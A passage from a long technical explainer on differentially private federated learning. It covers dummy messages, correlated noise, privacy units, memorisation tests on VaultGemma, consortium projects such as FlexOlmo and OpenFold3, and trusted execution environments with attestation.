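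The count and the noisy sum depend on the same secret, so adding noise to the count and accounting for it separately does not solve the problem. Feldman and colleagues warn about combining related releases. A result plus random noise can be private, and that noise alone reveals nothing, but publishing both reveals the exact result.

Their own method, from November 2026, has contributors occasionally send *dummies*, messages that contain a noise share but no update. Each person decides at random whether to send one, independently of their data, and the server sees only the total number of messages. The analysis compares a batch that contains the woman's update with a batch of the same size that contains one more dummy instead, so the two sums differ by a single clipped update. This also solves the problem with full batches, because a dummy takes the place of her update and nobody else's update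 is added.

In the paper's numerical tests, a well-chosen distribution of dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches of 3,000 people, that is about 55 dummies, each as large as a real update, which adds less than 2% to the number of messages.

The method needs a layer of anonymity on top of secure aggregation, because ordinary secure aggregation shows the server who sent each message. In this example, a person sends a real update in a given round with probability 0.003 and a dummy with probability 0.000055, so a server that assumed a message from her was real would be right 98% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the removal of a person's data while her phone continues to send dummies. Feldman and colleagues leave the case where the phone drops out of the system to future work.

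### Noise that cancels across rounds

Kairouz and colleagues developed a method that does not require keeping secret who took part. Under plain gradient descent, the model after any round is the starting model plus the learning rate times the sum of all updates so far. Accuracy therefore depends on the noise in that sum, and a curator can choose later noise to cancel part of the earlier noise.

As a simple example, suppose the curator draws fresh noise in each round and subtracts half of the noise it added in the round before. If the fresh draws are Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, the first three rounds receive

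Z₁, then Z₂ − ½Z₁, then Z₃ − ½Z₂ + ¼Z₁.

In the running sum, the coefficient of Z₁ is 1, then ½, then ¾, and approaches ⅔. After many rounds, the running sum has about 4/9 of the variance it would have with independent noise of the same size.

An observer can undo part of this. Adding half of one round's release to the next cancels the correlation and leaves only fresh noise, but the result contains the new updates plus half of the previous ones. Each update therefore appears in two results, with weights 1 and ½. The squared weights add up to 1.25, so the fresh noise needs 25% more variance for the same ρ. Even so, for contributors who take part once in 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise in the final sum falls from 32 to 24.

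*Matrix factorisation* finds the best such pattern. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) factors A, the matrix that turns updates into running sums, as A = BC. The curator adds C⁻¹Z to the updates, where Z is a table of independent noise with one row per round. In the example above, C has ones on its diagonal and ½ just below it. A computer can search for the C that gives the least noise for a given privacy budget.

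Kairouz and colleagues' original method, *DP-FTRL* (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), uses a binary tree. Each leaf is one round's update, and each higher node is the sum of the updates below it. The curator adds independent noise to every node. With 1,024 rounds, each update is in 11 nodes, so each node needs a noise variance of 11 to keep ρ at ½. Any running sum needs at most ten nodes, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most about 10.5, compared with up to 32 when independent noise is added to each round's update.

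In the experiments, DP-FTRL was more accurate at every privacy level than DP-SGD without privacy amplification by sampling. It was also more accurate than DP-SGD with amplification when ε was moderate or large.

### How often and how far apart

With correlated noise, the budget depends on when someone takes part as well as how often. In the example that subtracts half of the previous noise, a contributor who takes part once has ρ = ½. Taking part twice, in rounds far apart, gives ρ = 1. If the two rounds are consecutive, the second update is added to the remaining half of the first, so the weights become 1, 1½ and ½, and ρ rises to 1.4.

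A guarantee of this kind must therefore state a maximum number of appearances and a minimum gap between them. Kairouz and colleagues published a correction to the conference version of their paper, which had not allowed for one person contributing several times to the same node of the tree. If someone takes part three times, the top of the tree can move by three clipping lengths, so its contribution to ρ is nine times that of a single appearance. After the correction, DP-FTRL needed a larger ε to overtake DP-SGD in runs with many passes over the data.

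Correlated noise helps most when people take part rarely. Someone who pushes the model in the same direction in all 1,000 rounds can move the final sum by 1,000 clipping lengths. For ρ = ½, the noise in that sum must then have a standard deviation of at least 1,000 clipping lengths. Independent noise already achieves this minimum, so correlating the noise cannot reduce it further. The twenty organisations take part in every round, so correlated noise could reduce the noise in some intermediate models but not in the final sum.

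### Correlating noise without a curator

A curator can subtract part of last round's noise because it has stored that noise. With noise shares, last round's noise is spread over phones that may never return, and the server must not learn it. Each round's shares are therefore independent of the last, and all of their noise stays in the running sum. The twenty organisations could each store their own shares and subtract half of them in the next round, but they would gain little because they take part in every round.

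Google avoided the problem in its phone keyboard by adding the correlated noise itself. Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues (*Secure Stateful Aggregation*, 2024) note that the keyboard system aggregated users' updates securely, but what Google saw internally was not differentially private. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes using secure hardware instead to manage the noise and the participation history.

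Ball and colleagues propose having the server store encrypted sums from earlier rounds. The current group of contributors holds the key in shares and passes new shares to the next group, so nobody holds the whole key. The server can calculate weighted sums of the encrypted values, and the contributors jointly decrypt only the result, which already contains the correlated noise. For 1,000 rounds with ten million 16-bit entries, they calculate that each contributor uploads 35 to 53 megabytes, about two to three times as much as without protection. They tested the amount of communication but did not train a model, and their proof assumes that contributors follow the protocol.

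In *DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024), each group secret-shares the noise itself with the next group. The protocol tolerates contributors who send false values, because those values can add errors to the model but cannot weaken anyone's privacy. The cost estimates assume that fewer than a third of each group is corrupt or drops out.

They trained a model to predict the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Training lasted 2,052 rounds, and each person waited at least 342 rounds before taking part again, so no one took part more than six times. With 40 people per round, accuracy was five to six percentage points higher than with fresh noise shares, and close to the accuracy with a curator. The comparison favored fresh shares, because their privacy budget included a reduction in privacy loss from sampling that would not hold against the server.

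The model had only about four million parameters. In groups of 64, each person needed 25 megabytes per round to pass on the noise with the tree, or up to 4.7 gigabytes with the best factorisation, while ordinary secure aggregation needed 16 megabytes. The members split the work of passing on the noise, so each person transfers less data in a larger group. By the paper's formula, 3,000 people training LoRA's million parameters for 1,000 rounds would each need at most about 12 megabytes to pass on the noise with the best factorisation.

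If a server fills one group entirely with fake participants in these protocols, that group would receive the whole key or all the shares, and could use them to remove noise from earlier rounds. The same attack on ordinary secure aggregation exposes nothing about other rounds. Ball and colleagues say that practical protection against fake participants still needs work.

A small group of computing parties can also generate all the correlated noise inside the MPC. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) does this for organisations that hold different information about the same people. The parties fix the participation schedule in advance, which suits a consortium better than a large number of phones. They still have to generate one secret noise value for each parameter in each round, and generating a million such values took hours or days in the tests described earlier.

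### The premises side by side

| Accounting result | What it assumes | Does multi-party training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up ρ for independent Gaussian noise | A limit on the rounds each contributor joins, and enough honest noise in every round | Yes, if contributors enforce the limit themselves |
| Composition of shuffled rounds | A large honest crowd in every round, and a shuffler that does not collude with the server | Possible for a million people, but not for twenty organisations |
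| Amplification by Poisson sampling | Independent random batches whose members and size stay secret | Not against a server that invites contributors; possibly against outsiders |
| Sampling with a fixed maximum batch size | As above, plus an allowance for overflowing batches | Same limits as Poisson sampling |
| Random check-ins | A trusted server and private communication | Not against the server |
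| Random allocation | Secret random schedules that contributors can keep to | Difficult for phones; the server also sees who takes part |
| Dummies with visible counts | Secure aggregation and anonymous messages; phones keep sending dummies | Only with an added anonymity layer |
| Correlated noise from a curator | Limits on how often and how close together contributors take part, and a curator that keeps the noise secret | Yes against outsiders, but not against the curator |
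| Correlated noise under secure aggregation | The same participation limits, and enough honest contributors in every group | In principle; the trained models are small |

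## Whether the guarantee protects a text, a person or an organisation

Two developers can publish the same ε for different privacy units. One guarantee may cover a few paragraphs of text, and the other everything that a hospital contributed.

| Privacy unit | Neighbouring datasets differ by | What an observer may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One block of text, such as 1,024 tokens | Anything that recurs in other blocks |
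| Record | One document, hospital visit or payment | Patterns across several records of one person |
| Person | Everything one person contributed | Facts about that person's hospital, bank or employer as a whole |
| Organisation | Everything one organisation contributed | Whatever the other organisations' data reveal without it |

The unit a guarantee protects does not always match a whole document or all the text about a person. For *VaultGemma*, Google packed documents into fixed-length sequences, so a long document can fill several sequences and a short one can share its sequence with others. A guarantee for one person covers what that person contributed, but not what other people wrote about them.

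### Several records from one person

A guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for k records, which is called *group privacy*. To see how much weaker, remove a person's k records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k removals can change it by e^(kε). Each removal also adds a δ, which the factors from the other removals magnify. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *ULDP-FL*, give the budget for k records as

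(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ).

As the guarantee is extended to more sequences, δ grows very fast. VaultGemma's guarantee for one sequence has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. For five sequences, ε is 10 and δ is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. For ten sequences, δ is 0.07, and for twelve it exceeds 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation. In one release, k clipped updates can move the sum by up to k times the clipping length, so ρ grows with k². If the unit in the running example is one record, with ρ = ½ and an ε of 6.6, then a person with five records has a ρ of 12.5 and an ε of 43. Multiplying 6.6 by five gives a lower ε of 33, but the δ that goes with it is over 10,000, and a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

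Kato and colleagues calculated how ε grows with the number of records protected together, using a typical run of DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 5, a sampling rate of 1% and 100,000 steps. The value of ε was 2.85 for one record at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 2,100 for 32 records. Much of that increase comes from a loose conversion. If we treat the whole run as one Gaussian release and multiply its ρ by 32², ε is roughly 300, which is still too high to offer meaningful protection.

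A developer who wants to protect people can multiply the noise by the largest number of records anyone has, or limit how many records each person has and discard the rest. Combining each person's gradients and clipping the total usually works better, because one person can then move the sum by at most the clipping norm, however much she has written. But the developer has to know who wrote each text, which is rarely possible for text collected from the web.

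### VaultGemma and repeated passages

Google found no memorised text when it tested VaultGemma on a uniform sample of about a million pieces of its training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that a model was especially likely to have memorised. They started with 15,000 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Each passage occurred at least five times in the collection, and its first half always had the same continuation there.

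After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage, and its output was compared with the next 50. The last column of the table also counts outputs that differed from the original by less than 10%.

| Model | Reproduced exactly | Exactly or nearly |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
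| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts at each, VaultGemma reproduced 9.8% of the passages exactly and Gemma 2 2B reproduced 13.6%. In one case VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that identifies a file, and produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is about one in 10²⁴, so the model must have learned them from its training data.

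Google's result and this one are both compatible with a guarantee for single sequences. If a passage occurs in many sequences, the model can still learn it from the others when one is removed. Diwan and colleagues point out that a uniform sample consists mostly of text that probably occurs only once, for which the guarantee is strongest.

Group privacy also gives a rough idea of how many copies of the hash VaultGemma saw. If an unguessable passage occurred in only five training sequences, the model would reproduce it with probability below two in a million, which is the δ calculated above. Even if all 14,460 passages were like this, the expected number of exact reproductions would be about 0.02. The hash was therefore almost certainly in more than five sequences.

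That is plausible, because Google's collection of 13 trillion tokens is far larger than the Pile. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each sampled copy as a separate privacy unit. Five duplicates of a document, each sampled seven times, could produce at least 35 sequences, far too many for the guarantee to cover.

The 7.6% may include predictable passages that a good model can complete without having seen them. Diwan and colleagues could not check for this because Google has not released the training data. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B probably reflects model size as well as privacy, since Gemma 2 2B is twice as large and larger models tend to memorise more.

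Diwan and colleagues also tried to elicit personal details with 200 short prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving the email address of someone called Alice. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the details belonged to a real person. They stress that this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because they could not check whether the details were in the training data. Even if they were, published work contact details often appear on many web pages, and a guarantee for one sequence would not cover details repeated across several.

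### The same data in several organisations

Pooling data makes repetition harder to notice. A patient may attend three hospitals, a payment may appear in the records of both the sender's and the recipient's bank, and twenty companies may hold the same technical manual. Even if each organisation removes duplicates from its own data, these repetitions remain.

*Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines a guarantee that covers everything the organisations together hold about one person. If the organisations add their noise independently, the person's total ε is at most the sum of the organisations' ε values, and the total δ is at most the sum of their δ values. With zCDP, the ρ values are added instead. If three hospitals hold a patient's data and each publishes an update with ρ = 0.5, the patient's total ρ is 1.5. This gives an ε of about 12, compared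 with 6.6 for one hospital's update.

The total is higher if the hospitals share one draw of noise, as they do with a curator or with noise shares. The patient can then move the sum by three clipping lengths, so ρ is 4.5 and ε is about 23. If each of the twenty organisations holds one copy of a text, ρ for that text is 200 and ε is about 320.

Organisations can also jointly reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Liu and Li give an example in which one hospital holds a random bit, and another holds the same bit if a patient is healthy and the opposite bit if she is ill. No one can infer her health from either bit alone. But if both hospitals publish their bits using randomised response with ε = 1, someone who compares the two answers can guess her health correctly 61% of the time.

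Liu and Li find that if each organisation's answer is one bit, an attacker needs answers from on the order of ln(n)/ε² organisations to pick one person out of a population of n. For a million people and ε = 1, that is roughly a hundred organisations. This offers little reassurance for training, because each organisation sends far more than one bit in every round.

Organisations can avoid these increases if they coordinate. In Kato and colleagues' method, each organisation clips each person's update and multiplies it by a weight, and a person's weights add up to 1 across all organisations. A patient of three hospitals might have a weight of one third at each, so she moves the total by at most one clipping length.

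The best weights depend on how many records each hospital has for the patient, and the hospitals may not want to disclose those numbers. Kato and colleagues therefore designed an encrypted protocol to calculate the weighted sum. They assume that the organisations do not collude and have already agreed on a common identifier for each person. Text has no such identifier, and two documents that differ by a few words are harder to match than two patient numbers.

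### Hiding an organisation or hiding its records

If the privacy unit is the whole organisation, nobody has to count how many records each person has within it. In the running example, however, this choice gives the average update a noise length of about 1,600, even with a trusted curator.

Collecting more data at each organisation does not reduce the noise. If each has data on 50,000 people, for a total of a million, clipping still shrinks each organisation's combined update to a length of 1, and the noise still has to hide all of it. Only adding organisations would reduce the noise, and it would take a million of them to bring its length down to 0.03. A curator who hides one person instead of one organisation achieves 0.03 with the million people already in the data.

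Organisations can also hide individual records without a curator. Lowy and Razaviyayn study this approach, *inter-silo record-level differential privacy*, in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021). A silo is one organisation's separate store of data. Each organisation computes and clips an update for each of its records, sums the clipped updates, and adds enough noise to hide any single record. It sends only the noisy sum.

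Formally, all the messages an organisation sends during training must together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for its own records, whatever the other organisations hold or send. Patients have to trust their own hospital, which already has their records, but do not have to trust the server or any other hospital.

For an organisation with 50,000 people, the noise in its average has a length of 31,600/50,000, or about 0.63. Averaging the twenty organisations' results divides this by √20, to about 0.14. The table compares the options for one round with ρ = ½. Every figure doubles under the replacement convention, which Lowy and Razaviyayn use.

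| What the guarantee hides | Who adds the noise | Noise length, full model | Noise length, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A curator | 1,600 | 50 |
| One organisation | Each organisation | 7,100 | 220 |
| One person | A curator | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| One person | Each organisation | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| One person | Each person | 32 | 1 |

The fourth row looks like a good compromise for a consortium. It requires only 4.5 times as much noise as a curator would add, and it protects patients even if the other nineteen hospitals collude with the server. The hospitals could avoid the extra noise by dividing the curator's amount among themselves under secure aggregation, but each patient's privacy would then depend on the other hospitals adding their shares.

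Lowy and Razaviyayn also prove how much accuracy this approach costs. They measure the *excess risk*, which is the amount by which the trained model's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss. With N organisations, m records in each and d parameters, the best achievable excess risk is of order

1/√(Nm) + √d / (ε · m · √N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from having limited data and would be there without privacy. The second comes from the noise. With a curator, the second term has N in place of √N, which again makes it 4.5 times smaller for twenty organisations. A shuffler could achieve the same in theory, but twenty contributors are too few for the standard shuffling theorem.

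Noise adds no more error than the shortage of data does if the number of parameters, d, is at most about mε², where m is the number of people per organisation. For 50,000 people per organisation and ε = 1, the limit is about 50,000 parameters, a twentieth of what LoRA trains. A larger model can still learn, but noise then causes more of its error than the shortage of data does.

This result assumed that all the organisations' data came from the same distribution, which is unrealistic for a children's hospital and a cancer clinic. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited*, proved that the same rate is achievable however much the data differ. They also cut the number of communication rounds from order Nm to order (Nm)^(1/4) for smooth losses, when d is similar to m and ε is constant. Ignoring constants, training on data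 from a million people in total would take about 32 rounds instead of about a million.

Both proofs require a convex loss, which has no valleys where training could get stuck above the lowest point. Language models do not have convex losses, so the error rates above are only a rough guide to how well one would train. The privacy guarantee does not depend on the shape of the loss, and *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2022) applies the same privacy definition to non-convex losses.

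Hiding each record also does little to hide the organisation. The server receives each hospital's noisy update separately and could learn that one of them treats unusually many cases of a rare disease. Group privacy for 50,000 records gives no useful limit on what the server can learn this way. A hospital whose main duty is to its patients may accept this, but a company that wants to hide what it is working on is less likely to.

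### What multi-organisation projects protect

The largest of three recent examples is FlexOlmo, a language model with 37 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model without pooling data or exchanging updates in every training round. Each data owner starts from the same public model, trains an extra module on its own data and hands over the module's weights. The combined model then selects which modules to use for each token. An owner can withdraw by having its module removed.

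Shi and colleagues assembled the seven "closed" datasets themselves, from sources such as news, code and Reddit posts, so no outside organisation risked its secrets. They did not use differential privacy, so the model has no privacy unit. Instead, they tested how much text an attacker could extract. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and had it try ten times to continue the text.

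Shi and colleagues counted a document as extracted if any attempt produced text at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module. A public model that had never seen the data scored 0.1%, so a few matches occur by chance. They consider FlexOlmo's rate acceptable for owners who can tolerate a small leak, and recommend differentially private training for anyone with sensitive data.

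An owner could do that without the others' cooperation, which would amount to inter-silo record-level privacy. But FlexOlmo keeps the modules separate instead of averaging them, so the owners' noise would not partly cancel. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, or about 49 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. For private training from scratch on that much data, the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues would give a model of between 49 million and 330 million parameters, while each FlexOlmo module has more than four billion. Starting from a public model helps, but nobody has shown how well a private module of this size would work.

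Drug companies have pooled data that really is secret. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. The software company Apheris coordinated the project and reports in *AlphaFold is running out of data* that the companies trained on 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held out for testing, the share of drug-like molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%.

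The companies combined their models after every ten optimiser steps. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* says this was done in a "privacy-preserving manner", but Apheris does not mention differential privacy, a privacy budget or a privacy unit. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* refers instead to contracts and to simulated attacks on the trained models. A model that withstands those attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one.

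The amount of noise needed would depend heavily on whether the guarantee protects a company or a single structure. Apheris says a typical update is about two gigabytes, which would be 500 million 32-bit numbers. With the running example's settings, hiding one of the five companies would take a noise length of about 4,500 in the average, even with a curator. Hiding one structure would take about 2.5 if each company added its own noise. But a company often has many structures of the same protein, so hiding each one separately might not hide which protein the company is targeting.

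The third project did use differential privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) is by a team from NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company. They simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, in what JPMorgan describes as a secure sandbox on NVIDIA's cloud. Their model was tiny, with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons.

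Each simulated bank ran DP-SGD on its own payments and sent the resulting model to the server. The noise was added before anything left the bank, as in inter-silo record-level privacy, and the guarantee protected individual payments. The table shows the F1 score after 100 rounds. This score combines the share of frauds that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

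| Privacy budget for the whole run | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.920 |
| ε = 50 | 0.889 |
| ε = 10 | 0.879 |
| ε = 1 | 0.791 |

In a separate comparison without differential privacy, banks that trained alone averaged only 0.643. Joint training therefore seems well worth the noise even at ε = 1, at least on synthetic data with simple fraud patterns.

The guarantee is weaker than these values of ε suggest. Roth and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁵, which is more than one divided by the number of payments at each bank, when it should be well below that. Bank customers also make more than one payment. At ε = 10, the general group-privacy formula gives no guarantee for a customer with just three payments, and treating the run as a single Gaussian release gives an ε of about 39. If those payments went to customers of other banks in the consortium, the recipients' banks would also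 hold records of them, and those banks' privacy budgets would have to be added.

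## The cloud provider as curator

The five simulated banks in the fraud test all ran on one company's cloud. That does no harm when the payments are synthetic, but a real consortium may well rent its machines from one provider too. The proofs for shuffling and secure computation assume that certain parties don't share what they see, but a provider that hosts all of those parties can see everything they see, even if none of them collude.

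### One provider behind several parties

Suppose a consortium runs its shuffler and its server as two virtual machines in the same cloud. The provider can read both machines' memory, so it can match reports to senders as if the shuffler and the server had colluded. In the earlier example with a million people, the guarantee against the provider is then only the local ε₀ = 8, not the shuffled batch's ε = 1.09.

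MPC can fail in the same way. A provider that hosts every server can recombine the secret shares itself, even if rival companies rent the machines.

Encrypting the updates helps only if the provider cannot get the key. The provider can get a key stored in its own key-management service or in the memory of one of its ordinary virtual machines.

If all twenty organisations compute their updates in the same cloud, the provider can read their records before anyone applies a mask or adds noise. Secure aggregation then protects the organisations from one another, but not from the provider.

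People often describe such systems as "separated" without saying what is separate:

| What is separate | Whom this stops | Whom this does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, with one operator | An intruder who breaks into one machine | The operator's own administrators |
| Accounts at one provider | Someone who steals one account's password | The provider |
| Legal entities that rent from one provider | A dishonest employee of one entity | The provider |
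| Legal entities with separate providers | Any one entity or provider acting alone | Entities or providers that collude, or courts that can order all of them to disclose data |

Only the last arrangement comes close to meeting the proofs' assumptions. Even then, two subsidiaries of one parent company are legally separate but answer to the same managers.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

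A trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated hardware in which Google ran its original shuffler, is another way to keep the provider from reading the data. In the cloud, a TEE is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the *hypervisor*, the provider's software for running virtual machines. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

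Contributors also need to know which program is running inside. *Attestation* tells them, typically like this:

1. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads.
2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the public key. The chip maker vouches for the signing key.
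4. The contributor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the program it expects, and encrypts its data with the public key.

If somebody changed the program to add no noise, its hash would change and the contributor would refuse to send data. Somebody still has to check the source code for errors and confirm that it compiles to software with the hash the contributor expects.

Attestation also doesn't establish who owns the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to a TEE. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.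 The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, among others.

### Google's system, step by step

Google has moved the training of its phone keyboard models into TEEs. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which set out the underlying design, gives two reasons for going beyond MPC. MPC is vulnerable to fake participants, and adding noise in shares reduces accuracy because the shares are hard to correlate between rounds.

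Google tried the approach on simpler statistics first. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes finding, in two days, 3,600 Indonesian words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. The privacy budget was ε = ln 3 per device per week, the same ε as in the tax survey, but the noise was added centrally.

The training system that Daly and colleagues describe uses both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. It works as follows:

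1. A developer writes the training program in Python. An *access policy* contains the program itself and the hashes of the software allowed to run it, and Google publishes this policy in a public log.
2. A phone obtains a public key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs. The phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, binds them to the policy and uploads them.
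4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program in a TEE. The key service checks the TEE's attestation and releases decryption keys only if the software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model on the decrypted data and adds the noise inside the TEE. It can pass work to other TEEs after checking their attestations too.
6. Only noisy results leave the TEE unencrypted. In an example policy, the program calculates its total ρ in advance and refuses to run if the value exceeds 0.58.

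This is the central model again, except that the curator is now a program that outsiders can read, running on a machine that its operator should be unable to see inside. Because the program holds all the noise, it can correlate the noise between rounds.

The design also has to stop Google from running the same round repeatedly. If each run released the same sum with fresh noise, averaging 100 releases would reduce the noise to a tenth. But long training runs can crash, so the program has to be able to restart. In Daly and colleagues' example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service records the latest release, so a new TEE may resume only from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205.

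Phone owners still rely on independent auditors, because hardly any owners will read the log themselves. They also rely on Google, which supplies the keyboard app that makes the checks on the phone. Checking that app takes expert work, but previously outsiders could not check the server's side of the system at all.

The new system also collects more sensitive data. Phones used to send model updates but now upload the training examples themselves, so privacy depends more on the encryption and the TEE.

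### Collecting the data before training

The older system trained in rounds, each of which needed thousands of phones that were charging, on Wi-Fi and able to finish the computation. While it trained a Japanese model for 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never completed it.

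In the new system a phone only has to prepare one upload. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available devices that had not uploaded by then had no suitable data.

Because the data is already stored, the program can also choose whose data to use in each round. For an English model, it had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, it used no upload more than three times. In the older system, some devices could have taken part eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between turns.

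| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices used, Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Most rounds for any device, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between those rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ of the English models in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time of those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The noise multiplier falls by a factor of 1.85. Going from eight rounds to three would lower it by a factor of √(8/3), or about 1.6, if the noise were independent. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from the longer gaps and from a pattern of correlated noise chosen to suit them.

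The older system would have needed a multiplier of 9.54 for the same ρ. Google trained the older model with a multiplier of 7.38, which implies a ρ of about 0.39 after 5,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues add that comparing multipliers understates the improvement in accuracy, because correlated noise also reduces accuracy less when devices take part less often.

Each arm of the live test had 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same with the best model from the new system, despite its smaller ρ. Google therefore used the improvement to strengthen privacy, and the test does not measure how much better the model could have been at the old privacy budget. The team tried only one training configuration per model, so tuning might improve the results.

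### No discount for sampling

Daly and colleagues do not claim privacy amplification from sampling. Google stores the encrypted uploads, so it can see which ones the TEE fetches each round, though it can't read them. As with secure aggregation, sampling therefore does not lower ε against the operator.

They suggest two remedies. The system could shuffle the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, so that Google no longer knows which upload came from which device. Or the program could fetch more uploads than it needs. If it fetched 65,000 and secretly used 6,500, Google would know only that each had a one-in-ten chance of being in the batch. That would lower the published ρ without changing the noise, but the TEE would have to load ten times as much data.

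### From ten million parameters to a billion

Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the running example's size. The experiments ran on as few as 14 machines, without GPUs. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need GPUs inside the protected environment and faster communication between the TEEs.

The keys also expire, which limits how long training can last. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days left to produce results. A larger model would need more computing power or keys that last longer, but longer-lasting keys also leave the uploads exposed for longer.

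According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, fully support trusted execution environments (TEEs) across processors and GPUs. The previous generation, including the H100, has to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably. The A100 and earlier GPUs have no TEE.

Ge and colleagues propose a way to use older GPUs for a somewhat different purpose. They want a company that already holds the data to prove that it trained with the promised noise, since it could get a better model by leaving the noise out. An ordinary GPU computes, clips and sums the gradients. A TEE on the main processor keeps the model, draws the noise and applies each update.

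The company controls the GPU, so it could send the TEE false gradients that steer the model towards one trained without privacy. To catch this, the TEE secretly picks random steps and recomputes them. If it checked 5% of the steps, for example, a company that cheated on 50 steps would have about an 8% chance of going undetected.

The results from the GPUs and the ordinary processors never match exactly, because the two round differently. A company could hide small changes within whatever difference the TEE tolerates. The TEE therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops training if the total grows too large.

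Ge and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, which each have about 350 million parameters. Training with verification took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Running everything inside the processor's TEE took eight to nine times as long. They report that zero-knowledge proofs can make training more than a thousand times slower, even for models with only 10 million parameters.

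The checks catch frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. In the tests, cheating on 50 steps improved most results by less than one percentage point and none by more than 2.3, so a company that only wants a better model has little reason to cheat. Cheating also caused no measurable extra leakage under two attacks that test whether an example was in the training data.

But the formal guarantee can collapse. For N records and M false steps out of T, Ge and colleagues show that ε can grow by a factor of roughly

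2N√(M/T).

With 100,000 records and cheating on 0.5% of the steps, that is about 14,000. To do that much damage, the company would have to write one person's data into the model through its false gradients. As Ge and colleagues argue, it would gain nothing by doing so, but the certificate still doesn't prove the stated ε. It is evidence about a company with ordinary motives.

This method also does not stop a cloud provider from reading the data, because the records are unprotected while the GPU processes them. A consortium would have to run it on hardware that the contributors trust with their raw data.

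*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that trains on its own machines but runs software supplied by an outside company, which might send out raw records by mistake or on purpose. In this design, the hospital's accelerator chip clips the gradients, adds the noise and tags the result. Only tagged data may leave the machine, and only until the hospital's privacy budget runs out.

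In simulations of four accelerators, this slowed training by less than 0.3% and added less than 0.01% to the chip's area. It would require new chips. The hospital has to trust its own hardware and operating system, but not the cloud provider that sums the results, because the results already contain the noise. Accuracy is the same as when organisations add their own noise in software.

### Attacks on the hardware

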